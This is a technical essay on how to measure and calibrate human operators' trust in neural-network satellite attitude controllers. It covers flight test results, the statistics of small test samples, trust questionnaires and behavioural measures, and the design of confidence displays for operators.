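Djebko and colleagues present the classical controller as a reference, not as a fair comparison. Its designers tuned it by hand for a mission whose strictest pointing requirement was 17 degrees. The table therefore gives little evidence about whether neural networks make better controllers than classical methods.

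An operator who stopped using the network would switch to the classical controller. However little effort went into that controller, its record gives her P_man, the chance that the alternative to the network does the job. Which controller she should prefer depends on the accuracy she needs. When the researchers relaxed the tolerance to 2 degrees, the classical controller also reached the target on every turn, though on one of them its roll error later grew to 5.6 degrees. At 17 degrees, these flights give her no reason to prefer the network.

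InnoCube has no star tracker, and the researchers estimated its orientation only by adding up gyroscope readings. The controller used the same estimate, so if the gyroscope drifted, the satellite could have pointed slightly wrong while the recorded error stayed under 1 degree. The results show how well the network controlled the satellite given its sensors, but an operator who wants to point a camera at a particular panel also needs to know the true pointing error.

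In July, AFRL, the Air Force laboratory that ran STARS, announced the second flight, in which a neural network controlled a CubeSat's orientation within a single orbit without human intervention (AFRL, 2026). AFRL called the basic capability "proven in orbit" but gave no performance figures. Its description matches the Sun-avoidance flight that Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues analyse. In their data, the simulated and actual orientations usually differed by less than 5 degrees, and the largest differences came while the satellite was settling after big turns.

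The researchers produced those simulated curves after the flight, using the satellite's real starting conditions. This is a fair way to check a simulator's physics, but it is easier than forecasting, because nobody knows the exact starting state days or weeks ahead. An operator planning next week's pass has only a forecast to work from, and the researchers value pre-flight tests for trends and expected bounds rather than exact predictions.

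In both flights the network succeeded without help from a safety system. AFRL's watchdog and guardrails ran in shadow mode, so they could not correct anything. InnoCube's equivalent would have switched the controller off if it crossed a limit, but it never had to act.

### Where the simulators were wrong

Engineers call the difference between a controller's behaviour in simulation and on the real machine the simulation-to-reality gap. They usually address it by varying the simulated satellite's properties during training so that the network does not depend on exact values. Djebko and colleagues varied the satellite's moments of inertia (its resistance to being turned) by up to 15% and added sensor noise based on measurements in a vacuum chamber.

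The wheels had problems that this variation did not cover. Besides starting late, they sometimes failed to respond to commands near zero speed, and their speed readings could jump by more than 150 revolutions per minute. In one manoeuvre, an unresponsive wheel contributed to a settling time of 132 seconds. The researchers chose not to correct the simulator with flight data because they wanted to see whether the network would cope without that correction.

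The controller coped with the real satellite, but more slowly than in simulation. In the repeated series, the simulated satellite settled in 14 to 38 seconds and the real one in 44 to 96. The average settling time roughly doubled, from 34 seconds to 66.

Whether that gap matters depends on the requirement. For a requirement to settle within 1 degree, the simulator correctly predicted seven successes in seven. With a 40-second limit added, it would still have predicted seven successes, but the satellite would have had none. So a team can't measure the gap once and subtract it from every simulated success rate.

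Some gaps come from ordinary mistakes that even a perfect model of the spacecraft's physics would not catch. After LIME's software reached orbit, Whitney and Melville found that it was passing telemetry to the network in the wrong columns, so wheel speeds went into inputs meant for other data. Some units also differed between the telemetry and the simulation. Neither mistake caused harm, because the network's outputs were only recorded and not used to control the satellite.

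### How much a run of successes proves

Suppose that a controller fails with probability p on each test and that the tests are independent. The chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Tests, all successful | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
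| 8 | 31% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 13 | 21% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The 2026 campaign included eight hardware tests and ten processor tests, and the two InnoCube series included 13 turns in total. A bound of 31% means that a controller with that failure rate would still pass all eight tests about one time in twenty, so eight clean tests are weak evidence against a failure rate that high. It does not mean that the controller probably fails that often.

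The actual test campaign probably supports a weaker claim than the table suggests. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues give the number of tests but no pass rate, and the processor tests did not all go well, since they revealed two faults. The team also changed the design during testing. Strictly, the count of tests restarts after each fix, because a success by an earlier version is not a trial of the version that flew.

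It is also doubtful that InnoCube's seven repeated turns were independent tests. The satellite made them one after another within a quarter of an hour, with the same wheels in much the same state, so any condition during that time that helped the controller would probably have helped it in all seven.

The formula may also be too pessimistic, because it ignores everything engineers know apart from the count. Close agreement between the simulations and the hardware is some reason to think the simulator is right about cases nobody has tried on hardware. After eight clean tests, a sensible engineer might well put the failure rate far below 31%, but she should tell the operator that her estimate is a judgement.

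The 0.1% in the last row is the easiest figure to misuse. A run of 3,000 simulated successes bounds the failure rate only for the conditions the simulator models. If the simulated wheels always start immediately, another 27,000 successful runs would lower the bound to 0.01% without testing a wheel that starts late. The real failure rate also includes failures that the simulator misses because it models something incorrectly, and more simulation doesn't measure those.

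Fast simulations are still useful because they are the only practical way to search thousands of combinations of conditions for the ones in which the controller fails. Engineers can then test those combinations on hardware.

### From test results to a table for the operator

To give the operator a usable target for her trust, a team can organise its results by operating condition. The team first writes down what counts as a success, then picks conditions that affect the controller's performance and that the operator can see or look up before she has to decide. For the inspection satellite, the lighting and the rotation of the object it inspects would qualify.

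The ranges used in training can help set the boundaries between conditions. Djebko and colleagues trained their flight controller with starting rotation rates of up to 5 degrees per second on each axis, so faster starts should have their own row. One of their flights began at about 6 degrees per second on one axis, and the controller settled in 58 seconds. With only that one success in the row, the formula gives an upper bound of 95% on the failure rate.

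A small table for the inspection satellite might look like this (all the results are invented):

| Light | Target's rotation | Simulated passes that succeeded | Hardware tests that succeeded | Upper bound on failure, from hardware | Scripted commands succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Slow | 990 of 1,000 | 10 of 10 | 26% | 60% |
| Good | Fast | 940 of 1,000 | 2 of 2 | 78% | 60% |
| Bad | Slow | 210 of 1,000 | No tests | Unknown | 60% |
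| Bad | Fast | No tests | No tests | Unknown | 30% |

In good light with a slow target, the operator should leave the network on. Even at the highest failure rate consistent with the hardware tests, it succeeds 74% of the time, while her scripted commands succeed 60% of the time. With a fast target, the network does well in simulation, but two hardware tests are too few to show that it beats the scripted commands. In bad light with a slow target, the simulated results are poor enough that she should take over. The last row has no results for the network, and the team should leave it blank. Filling it with the network's average would encourage the operator to trust the network in a condition where nobody has tested it.

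The number of tests that a row needs depends on how reliable the alternative is. Six hardware tests without a failure would show that the network beats scripted commands that work 60% of the time. If the scripts worked 95% of the time, the team would need 59. This comparison treats a failed pass as equally bad whichever controller was flying, so a team should require a wider margin if the network's failures are worse. The scripts' success rate is also an estimate, so the team needs to test the scripts too.

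A table covering four conditions with three levels each has 81 rows, so eight hardware tests would leave at least 73 of them empty. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues recommend that future missions focus their hardware tests on high-risk scenarios or final flight designs. For filling in the table, tests are most useful in rows where the choice between the network and the scripts is close, because a few results there could change what the operator does. A team that chooses its tests this way should not average their results afterwards, since difficult cases will be over-represented. When engineers retrain the network, they should clear its results and start again.

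### Readiness levels and staged plans

Space agencies already grade technologies by maturity, and an operator might hope to take her target from such a grade. The Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels, which Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues published in 2022, have nine levels for the autonomy and nine for people's trust in it. The autonomy levels run from an idea, through simulations and flight-like hardware, to success on several missions. The trust levels depend mostly on who is satisfied:

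- levels 1 and 2: the designer
- levels 3 and 4: a tester, at level 4 across several task conditions
- levels 5 to 7: an operator, in a simulated, then a relevant, then an operational environment
- level 8: an operator across several task conditions, including ones known to cause errors
- level 9: the whole community of operators

From level 3 up, the usual test is whether the system's performance is "acceptable and understandable" to that person. The levels do not specify a success rate or a number of trials, so two teams could honestly award level 8 to controllers that fail on 1% and 20% of passes, if their operators had different standards. A trust level also records only that people accept the system, while calibration is meant to check whether they are right to accept it. An operator who used a high trust level as her target would be matching her trust to other people's trust instead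 of to the controller's reliability.

The autonomy levels are closer to what she needs, but they mostly list the tests a team has run rather than the results. They also need editing, because the software criterion for level 7, where the autonomy may already be flying, repeats the one for level 3, which requires only early prototypes. Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues offer the levels as a starting point for discussion. A NASA risk scale that they reproduce does include probabilities, but its lowest category, "not likely", covers anything up to 20%. Fourteen independent tests without a failure would be enough to put a controller in that category.

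The scale is more useful for choosing which conditions to test. In a worked example about docking, the spacecraft repeats its approach from different angles and with light from different directions. Each of these conditions could be a row in the operator's table. The team could then replace "acceptable" with a rule, such as requiring the network's lowest plausible success rate to exceed that of the scripts in every row.

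Whitney and Melville propose a staged plan of their own for building operators' trust. It has six phases:

1. Train and test the network on a digital twin, a detailed simulation of the particular satellite.
2. Explain its behaviour in terms that operators understand, for instance with plots like the one of battery charge and wheel speed.
3. Test its interfaces on a ground model.
4. Test them on the satellite in orbit, without giving the network control.
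5. Let the network recommend actions, and have a person approve each one.
6. Let it act alone on types of action that people have approved in advance.

The first four phases were carried out with LIME, and the last two were left for later. The plan lets operators hand over one type of action at a time, which fits a table organised by condition. But it does not attach a success rate to any promotion, and the move to full autonomy depends on the operators' growing confidence. That is risky. LIME's software went through the early phases and into orbit while the network was still failing the sanity check in phase 2.

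The same paper describes a mission, the Distributed Observation Reasoning and Reaction Experiment (DORRE), that could supply better numbers. It would put eight small satellites in low Earth orbit to detect and respond to events. According to SSRL's *DORRE*, a project description by the Space Systems Research Laboratory at Saint Louis University, the satellites would run machine-learning software already flight-tested on an earlier CubeSat. Student teams on the ground would respond to the same events, and the researchers would score both the teams and the software on cost, timeliness, quality and operational risk.

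The people and the software would face identical events, so the experiment would measure P_auto and P_man under the same conditions. Neither the readiness levels nor the six phases require this. If the researchers reported the scores by type of event, an operator could see which events to leave to the software. But DORRE had not flown when Whitney and Melville wrote in 2025, and a student team's score may be a poor estimate of a professional operator's.

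## Measure trust and reliance separately

Once a team knows how often the controller succeeds in each condition, it can check whether an operator's trust matches that success rate. The team has to ask her how much she trusts the controller, but the ground software can record how much she relies on it. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022), a paper on AI systems that explain their outputs, argues for measuring trust and reliance separately in this way. Researchers often infer trust from how much people use a system instead, although people sometimes rely on systems they doubt.

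### Questionnaires

The most cited questionnaire on trust in automation, published by Jian and colleagues in 2000, has 12 statements for people to rate. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) reprints a version for an automated decision aid. Five statements express distrust ("The automated decision aid is deceptive") and most of the others express trust ("The automated decision aid is dependable"). Researchers can combine the ratings into one score or score trust and distrust separately. The National Academies see merit in measuring distrust separately, because some evidence suggests distrust is a related attitude rather than low trust.

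Several of these statements fit a satellite controller badly. Such a neural network has no intent to be suspicious of, and an operator asked to rate its "integrity" must guess what the question means. A newer questionnaire by Chancey and colleagues follows Lee and See's distinction between beliefs about performance and beliefs about process. *A Mental Model Based Framework of Trust* (2023) adapts this questionnaire for a robot that stacks blocks, with statements such as "I recognize how to assess whether the robot is completing its task well." If an operator rates the controller as reliable but disagrees with the equivalent statement about it, she trusts it on its record alone, which is useful to know when designing her display.

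Operators usually fill in a trust questionnaire after a session, so that it doesn't disturb their work. This gives one score for the whole session, and *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026) warns that such scores may miss changes in trust from moment to moment. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) points out that many researchers write their own questions, which makes it hard to compare their results or even to be sure that they measured trust.

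### Repeated single ratings

To follow trust during a session, a team can ask the operator one question after every manoeuvre. This interrupts her and may make her think about the controller more than she otherwise would. Ratings at fixed times can also combine the effects of several events. If a robot behaves erratically and then completes its task, a rating at the end covers both. *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task* (2024) recommends letting people rate their trust whenever they choose, which ties a change in trust to the event that caused it. However, a busy operator may forget to rate anything, most likely when something is going wrong.

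A single rating does not replace a questionnaire. In *Assessing the relationship between subjective trust, confidence measurements, and mouse trajectory characteristics* (2023), people's average rating after each trial correlated with an established trust scale at a strength of only about 0.2. (The text calls the correlation negative but prints a positive number.)

Single ratings can pick up differences that a questionnaire misses, though. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), 418 people in the UK judged an AI system's predictions about 15 skin lesions. Some had learned beforehand that small distortions of an image could change the prediction a lot. They rated individual cases differently from people who had received the least information, but the two groups' questionnaire scores did not differ once the researchers allowed for differences between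 people.

The participants rated each case on trust, trustworthiness and likely accuracy, and the three ratings correlated at 0.87 to 0.93, so asking all three questions added little. A team could instead ask operators only how likely a manoeuvre is to succeed, and compare their answers directly with the outcomes.

### Behaviour

Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, list behavioural measures that suit aviation research, including whether a person switches the automation on unprompted, follows its recommendations or overrides it, and how long they take to respond to an alert. Software at a satellite ground station could log all of these without interrupting the operators.

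Logs record what an operator did but not why. This is a particular problem for an operator on the loop, because the controller keeps flying the spacecraft if she does nothing. A manoeuvre she watched and approved looks the same in the log as one she never noticed. The team could make her confirm each manoeuvre, but that would change the job into supervision in the loop. The team could instead record her checks, such as when she opens a telemetry page or compares the desired and actual commands. This disturbs her less and at least shows that she was looking.

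An operator's confidence in her own ability matters too. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) reports a warehouse management experiment in which people used automation more when their trust in it was high relative to their self-confidence. If a team asks an operator only about the controller, some of her choices will be hard to explain. The team should also ask how likely she thinks her scripted commands are to work, which is her estimate of P_man.

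### Physiological signals

Heart rate, skin conductance and pupil size can be recorded continuously without questioning the operator, but none of them is specific to trust. Ranes and her co-authors report that the physiological measures they had earlier judged suitable for flight medicine all tracked arousal, which is closer to stress than to trust. An operator's heart may beat faster because she doubts the controller, because the target has started to tumble or because her manager has walked in. The researchers recorded heart activity and eye movements in their study but left them out of the analysis of trust.

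Sensors can also get in the way, particularly if operators have to wear electrodes for an entire shift. Eye tracking is the most useful of these methods for a supervision desk because it shows which information the operator looked at, but an operator can look at a warning without taking it in.

### How weakly stated trust predicts use

Patton collected 25 correlations between people's stated trust in automation and how much they used or agreed with it. The correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71 and averaged 0.15, which means that differences in stated trust accounted for only about 2% of the variation in use or agreement.

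The highest correlation between trust and reliance comes from an experiment by Muir and Moray, who concluded that trust ratings could predict how people would use automation. But Patton's table lists two correlations from that work, 0.71 and −0.16, each based on six people. Correlations from larger groups are mostly positive and small.

People who trust automation more also appear to watch it less. Patton puts the correlation between trust and monitoring, measured by eye movements, at −0.31. This is stronger than the correlation between trust and use, but it comes from only two studies, with 35 and 6 participants.

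Experienced operators show a similar gap between what they say and what they do. Ranes and her co-authors had 17 US Army aviators handle four simulated flight tasks at once in trials of about five minutes. The aviators could hand any task to automation that was either 70% or 90% reliable, and they filled in the Jian questionnaire after each trial. Their trust scores did not predict how long they used the automation. Their use of it varied with the task and their workload. They switched it on unprompted in 59 of 68 trials for managing resources but in 25 of 68 for communications, and they followed its prompts more often when they felt busier.

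The aviators used the automation about equally at both levels of reliability, which suggests that their behaviour lacked resolution. But five minutes may have been too short for them to notice the difference, and a study of 17 people can easily miss a modest correlation.

Trust may still affect reliance. Patton's correlations compare different people, who may use the same scale differently, so that one person's 70 is another's 85. An individual operator could still rely on a controller more whenever her own trust rises. Trust and use tended to rise together in experiments that made the automation more reliable. But a later review, *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), found that higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised use. A team that tracks only the ratings would overestimate how much its operators' behaviour had changed.

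Measures of trust and reliance can also differ because they were taken at different times. *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) found different patterns in drivers' behaviour and their reported trust, but the researchers observed behaviour during each scenario and asked for ratings afterwards. The drivers may have changed their minds in between.

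### Studies that share a term but not a measure

*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024) covers 65 papers published between 2012 and mid-2022. Some define appropriate trust as a match between a system's perceived and actual performance. Another defines it as the share of tasks on which people followed correct predictions and rejected wrong ones, which is the accuracy of their final decisions. A related term, warranted trust, applies only when the system's trustworthiness caused the trust, so a match by chance does not count.

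The measurements vary as much as the definitions. Nearly 40% of the papers used self-reports, about 26% measured behaviour, and nearly 20% did both. The rest did not test users. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) similarly criticises researchers for distinguishing calibrated trust from appropriate reliance in theory but measuring them in largely the same way. Someone who reads that a display "improved calibration" should therefore check whether the researchers asked people about their trust or counted how often they accepted advice.

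A newer review suggests that researchers still have not settled on common measures. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found 22 studies that objectively measured whether people relied on AI advice appropriately, and they describe the field's concepts as fragmented. In 20 of the studies, people made decisions in several steps, typically by answering, seeing the AI's advice and then answering again, so researchers can count how often people switch to the AI's answer. A satellite team can't use that measure because an operator on the loop never gives a first answer.

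### Two operators and six scores

An operator can look well calibrated on a measure of trust but poorly calibrated on a measure of reliance, or the reverse. Suppose a controller performs 100 manoeuvres, of which 90 are good and 10 are bad. Operator A says she trusts it 90% and never intervenes. Operator B says she trusts it 70% and intervenes 20 times, which stops 8 bad manoeuvres but interrupts 12 good ones.

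| Score | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated trust minus the controller's success rate | 0 points | −20 points |
| Manoeuvres left to the controller | 100% | 80% |
| Correct decisions (good ones left alone, bad ones stopped) | 90% | 86% |
| Bad manoeuvres caught | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Good manoeuvres interrupted | 0 of 90 | 12 of 90 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | Undefined | 1.95 |

If calibration is measured as the gap between trust and reliability, A is perfectly calibrated and B trusts the controller too little. Their rates of reliance are equally far from 90%. A also makes more correct decisions than B, because most manoeuvres are good and leaving them all alone is usually right. Correct decisions are the behavioural measure that Mehrotra and colleagues found most often. But A never intervenes, and so gives no protection against failure.

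Sensitivity comes from signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell two things apart from her tendency to choose one of them. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) uses it to describe people who work with automated classifiers. For an operator, the thing to detect is a bad manoeuvre. H is the share of bad manoeuvres on which she intervenes and F is the share of good ones:

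d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For B, H is 8/10 and F is 12/90, so d′ is 0.84 − (−1.11), or about 1.95. An operator who intervened 20 times at random would, on average, stop two bad manoeuvres, interrupt 18 good ones and have a d′ of zero.

Some researchers label the outcomes the other way round. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a hit means following correct advice and a false alarm means following wrong advice. With these labels, B's d′ stays the same but her hit rate becomes 78/90, so readers need to check the labels before comparing hit rates between studies.

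The formula does not work for A, because z is infinite when a share is zero. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to each count of interventions and 1 to each number of manoeuvres. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses this correction to score how well people tell AI teammates from human ones. For A, the correction gives a d′ of about 0.85, although she never intervened. This happens because the added half intervention is a much larger share of 10 bad manoeuvres than of 90 good ones. A team should always report the raw counts next to d′.

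A high d′ does not guarantee a better mission either. Suppose that scripted commands succeed 60% of the time, whichever manoeuvre they replace. B leaves 78 good manoeuvres alone and can expect 12 successes from her 20 interventions, for a total of 90, the same as A. If the scripts worked 95% of the time, B could expect 97. B can tell good manoeuvres from bad ones in both cases, but how readily she should intervene depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake.

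### Why higher average trust proves little

Designers often report that people trusted a system more with a new display. Even when the increase brings average trust closer to the controller's average reliability, the display may have made the operator's judgement worse. Return to the controller that usually fails in bad light, where one pass in ten takes place. The trust ratings here are invented:

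| Condition | Controller succeeds | Trust before the display | Trust with the display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good light | 98% | 80% | 95% |
| Bad light | 20% | 30% | 75% |
| Average over all passes | 90% | 75% | 93% |

The average gap shrinks from 15 points to 3, but the operator's overestimate of the controller in bad light grows from 10 points to 55. Her resolution also falls. Her trust now differs by 20 points between the two conditions, down from 50, while the controller's success rate differs by 78.

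Suppose her scripted commands succeed 60% of the time. Going by her own estimates, she would have taken over in bad light without the display, but with it she would leave the controller on. The overall success rate would then fall from about 94% to 90%.

To catch this, a team has to calculate the gap in each condition, not just the resolution. Mehrotra and colleagues give the example of a person whose trust is low in a nearly perfect system and slightly higher in a perfect one. Her trust moves in the right direction but is still far too low.

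The gap also depends on the unit of measurement. Subtracting a success rate from a questionnaire score makes little sense, because the score doesn't estimate a probability. Ventura and colleagues compared trust scores with several measures of the AI system's performance. Trust ratings for individual cases came closest to the system's accuracy on the cases people saw, while questionnaire scores mostly came closest to its recall, the share of melanomas it detected. The researchers suspect these matches could be due to chance. A team should choose which performance measure to compare trust with before it sees the results.

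### Designing an operator trial

A trial of a new display for the inspection satellite should use a simulator and participants who supervise spacecraft or are training to do so. The participants were novices in 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Novices can reveal a confusing layout, but they lack an operator's habits and knowledge of what a normal manoeuvre looks like.

The team should plan the failures in advance, using conditions in which the controller has done badly in tests. Every operator then faces the same failures, and the team knows which manoeuvres were bad without relying on anyone's judgement afterwards. The controller's reliability also has to vary during the trial. Mehrotra and colleagues cite Miller's argument that researchers cannot tell whether a display has calibrated people's trust unless they change how trustworthy the machine is.

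Some failures should occur while the display shows high confidence. If every failure came with a low number, an operator could score perfectly by following the display, and the trial would not show whether she could catch a failure that the display did not indicate. In their experiment, Ventura and colleagues gave every participant at least one case in which the AI system was confident and wrong.

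Operators also need to perform equally difficult manoeuvres without the new display, for comparison. If the same people use both versions, half should start with each, because otherwise improvement from practice could be mistaken for a benefit of the display. The two versions should differ only in the feature under test, since other changes to the new display, such as larger text and a better alarm, might help on their own.

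Each operator has to see enough failures for the team to estimate how well she detects them. B caught 8 of 10, but the 95% confidence interval for her true detection rate runs from about 44% to 97%. If she had caught 32 of 40, it would run from about 64% to 91%. Pooling the operators would narrow the interval but hide the differences between them. A and B together caught 40% of the bad manoeuvres, although A caught none of her 10 and B caught 80% of hers.

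Collecting 40 failures can bias the trial, because operators who see frequent failures expect more of them. If the controller fails on one manoeuvre in ten during the trial but one in 1,000 in orbit, the trial will probably overstate how many failures operators would catch in orbit. The team can reduce this bias by spreading the failures over many sessions and including some sessions without any.

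Repeated sessions are also necessary because people may use a display differently once it is familiar. Ventura and colleagues found no sign that participants' trust became better calibrated over the 15 cases, but the study took about half an hour and nobody told participants which predictions had been right.

During each session, the software should log interventions and checks, and the operator should estimate the controller's chance of success before she sees the result. She can fill in a questionnaire at the end. In a few sessions, the team should not ask for estimates. If operators intervene less often in those sessions, being asked was keeping them alert, and the trial's detection rates will be higher than those in normal operations, where operators aren't asked for estimates.

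## Show the operator how uncertain the system is

Test results show how often the controller fails in each condition. A confidence display adds an estimate of how likely the controller is to fail in the current manoeuvre. The estimate is useful if it separates the manoeuvres the operator should stop from those she should leave alone, so designing the display starts with the consequences of wrongly stopping a manoeuvre and of wrongly letting one continue.

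### When a risk is worth acting on

Suppose that intervening causes a loss of 1 unit, in fuel and time, and always prevents a failure that would cause a loss of 20. If the chance of failure is p, leaving the controller alone causes an average loss of 20p. Intervening is better when 20p is more than 1, so when p is above 5%.

A label such as "high confidence" can hide which side of that threshold a manoeuvre is on. If the label covers every manoeuvre with an 80–100% chance of success, the operator sees the same label whether the chance of failure is 2% or 15%. At 2% she should leave the controller on, because the average loss is 0.4, compared with 1 for intervening. At 15% she should intervene, because the average loss from leaving it on rises to 3.

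A precise number can also mislead the operator. If the display reads 2% when the true rate is 10%, the average loss per manoeuvre is 2 if she does nothing and 1 if she intervenes, so following the display doubles her loss. An error of the same size between 50% and 58% does no harm, because she would intervene at either figure. The estimate therefore has to be most accurate around the threshold for intervening.

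The 5% figure assumes that her intervention always works. If her scripted commands fail with probability q, intervening costs C and a failure costs L, she should intervene when

p > q + C/L

The threshold rises to 45% with scripts that succeed 60% of the time (q = 40%), and is 10% with scripts that succeed 95% of the time. The operator therefore needs to know her own chance of success, P_man, as well as the controller's chance of failure, and the display should show both together.

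### Uncertainty about the world, the model and the outcome

*Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI* (Tomsett, Preece and colleagues, 2020) separates two sources of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the world, such as a coin toss or sensor noise. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, such as when a target is unlike any in the training data. More data can reduce epistemic uncertainty but will not remove aleatoric uncertainty. Both contribute to uncertainty about the outcome, expressed as the chance that this manoeuvre will fail. The operator compares that chance with her threshold.

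Two estimates of a 10% chance of failure can rest on very different amounts of evidence. One might come from 100 failures in 1,000 tests and the other from one failure in ten. If the operator accepts both as her best estimate and has to decide immediately, she should do the same thing in both cases, but the difference matters when she can wait and find out more.

Suppose the chance of failure is either 2% or 18%, with equal probability, depending on how fast the target is rotating. The average is 10%, so an operator with a threshold of 5% should intervene, for a loss of 1. If another image would show the rotation rate, she could leave the controller on when the chance is 2% (expected loss 0.4) and intervene when it is 18% (loss 1), for an average loss of 0.7. The image is therefore worth up to 0.3. If the chance of failure is 10% at every rotation rate, the image is worth nothing for this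 decision.

*Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) argues that a single confidence score can hide which remedy a robot needs. The robot should ask for clarification if an instruction is ambiguous, observe again if an action's effect is in doubt, and use a different skill if its plan is infeasible. An operator would first want to know the chance of failure, and then enough about its source to choose between taking another image, switching to a different network and using scripted commands.

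### Where an estimate can come from

The satellite's network outputs a command without indicating whether it will work. Some networks trained by reinforcement learning produce a spread of possible commands, which the training algorithm samples to try different actions. A narrow spread means that the sampled commands will be similar, but they may all be bad, so the spread doesn't measure how likely a command is to work.

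Even when a network outputs probabilities, they can be a poor measure of its accuracy. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* cites an earlier experiment in which showing people the probability that an image classifier usually gives for its label did not raise their trust. Its own experiments used a separately learned score that tracked the machine's accuracy better. Trust rose by about 34% in one round and 52% in another, and people less often relied on the machine too much or too little. The change in reliance is better evidence that the score helped than the rise in trust.

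Engineers can estimate uncertainty by training an ensemble, a set of models that learn the same task from different random starting points or different samples of data. The models' outputs tend to be similar in situations that their training covered well and to differ elsewhere. For the inspection satellite, engineers could train five networks, use one to control the satellite, and measure how far the outputs of the other four differ from its output.

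However, disagreement between networks is not a probability of failure. Two networks might take the satellite around opposite sides of the target and both complete the inspection. Networks might also agree and be wrong because they all trained in the same flawed simulator. Engineers have to compare disagreement with actual outcomes before operators can use it to judge how likely a failure is.

A more direct method is for the ground computer to simulate the controller many times from the satellite's present state, varying whatever is unknown, and count the failures. This gives a probability that can be compared directly with the threshold, but it takes many runs. Five failures in 100 runs are consistent with a true simulated failure rate anywhere from about 2% to 11%, which could be above or below a 5% threshold. With 500 failures in 10,000 runs, the range narrows to about 4.6% to 5.4%, though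 extra runs can't correct mistakes in the simulator.

### Machine self-confidence

A research group centred on the University of Colorado Boulder has built a broader method around simulated outcomes. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, call it factorized machine self-confidence. "Self-confidence" here means a set of calculated scores, each of which compares some aspect of the system with a standard that a person has set. There are five:

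- alignment with the user's intent: whether the system's goals match what the user wants
- model validity: whether its model of the world fits what it observes
- solver quality: whether its method of choosing actions is good enough for this task
- expected outcome: whether the likely results meet the standard
- experience: what its record on similar tasks suggests

The group has worked out detailed calculations for solver quality and expected outcome. The others are harder to calculate, particularly intent, because there is no simple way to check that a mathematical description of a task includes everything the user cares about.

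The five scores depend on one another. In one of the group's simulations, a delivery robot had not finished computing its plan, and every simulated run ended with a negative reward, so its outcome score was correctly the lowest possible. But an operator who saw only that score could have blamed a difficult road network and cancelled the delivery, when the robot needed more computing time. The researchers recommend showing the outcome and solver scores together. They also suggest using the lowest of the five scores as a summary, though this summary would also hide the cause.

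The method suits systems that choose actions by planning with a model of their task. The inspection satellite's network has no such model, so its engineers would have to supply a simulator and run the assessment outside the network. The outcome score would be the easiest part to reuse, because it needs only a controller to simulate and a definition of success.

### Checking the estimate against what happens

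A confidence estimate is calibrated if the predicted frequencies match the observed ones, so that about 10% of the manoeuvres marked "10% chance of failure" do fail. To check this, engineers sort past predictions into bins, such as 0–5% and 5–10%, and compare the average prediction in each bin with the share that failed. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use the standard summary, which weights each bin's gap by the number of cases in it:

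gap = Σ (n_b / N) × |observed rate − average prediction|

Here n_b is the number of cases in bin b and N is the total. A display that always showed the average failure rate would have no gap, but it couldn't separate successes from failures. Rabanser and colleagues also measure discrimination, which is how often a success received higher confidence than a failure, across all pairs of the two. A third measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. It reflects both calibration and discrimination, and lower is better.

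The controller in the earlier example fails on 2% of passes in good light and 80% in bad light, and one pass in ten is in bad light. Three invented displays for it would score as follows. The last column uses the original penalties of 1 for intervening and 20 for a failure, and assumes that the operator follows the display and that intervening always prevents a failure.

| Chance of failure displayed | Calibration gap | Discrimination | Brier score | Average cost per pass |
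|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8% on every pass | 0 | 0.50 | 0.088 | 1.00 |
| 2% in good light, 80% in bad | 0 | 0.90 | 0.034 | 0.46 |
| 1% in good light, 4% in bad | 0.085 | 0.90 | 0.091 | 1.96 |

Discrimination counts ties as half. The third display ranks the passes correctly, but its figures never reach the 5% threshold, so the operator never intervenes. Its Brier score is almost the same as the first display's, yet following it costs nearly twice as much. The Brier score ignores the threshold, so a team should also calculate what its operators' decisions would cost.

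The third display also shows why readers should check what researchers mean by "calibration". *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) computes uncertainty scores from ensembles of learned controllers for robots that take instructions in words. It tests the scores' calibration mainly by the rank correlation between uncertainty and success. Even if the correlation were perfect, so that success always fell as the score rose, an operator couldn't read the score as a chance of failure.

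Engineers can correct displayed probabilities using a record of past predictions and outcomes. Two common methods, Platt scaling and isotonic regression, stretch or squeeze the scale without reversing the order of any two predictions. They could repair the third display but not the first, which doesn't rank the predictions. *Improving Robot Proficiency Self Assessment via Meta Assessment* (Cao, Crandall and Goodrich) instead trains a second model on four features to correct a robot's assessment of itself. In a simulated navigation task and a robot arm task, the second model matched the two standard methods on calibration and discriminated well where the original assessment had not.

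Eight tests are far too few to check a displayed failure rate of 2%, as the earlier table of upper bounds shows. Fifty tests would usually reveal a true rate of 10%, because that rate would produce at least two failures about 97% of the time.

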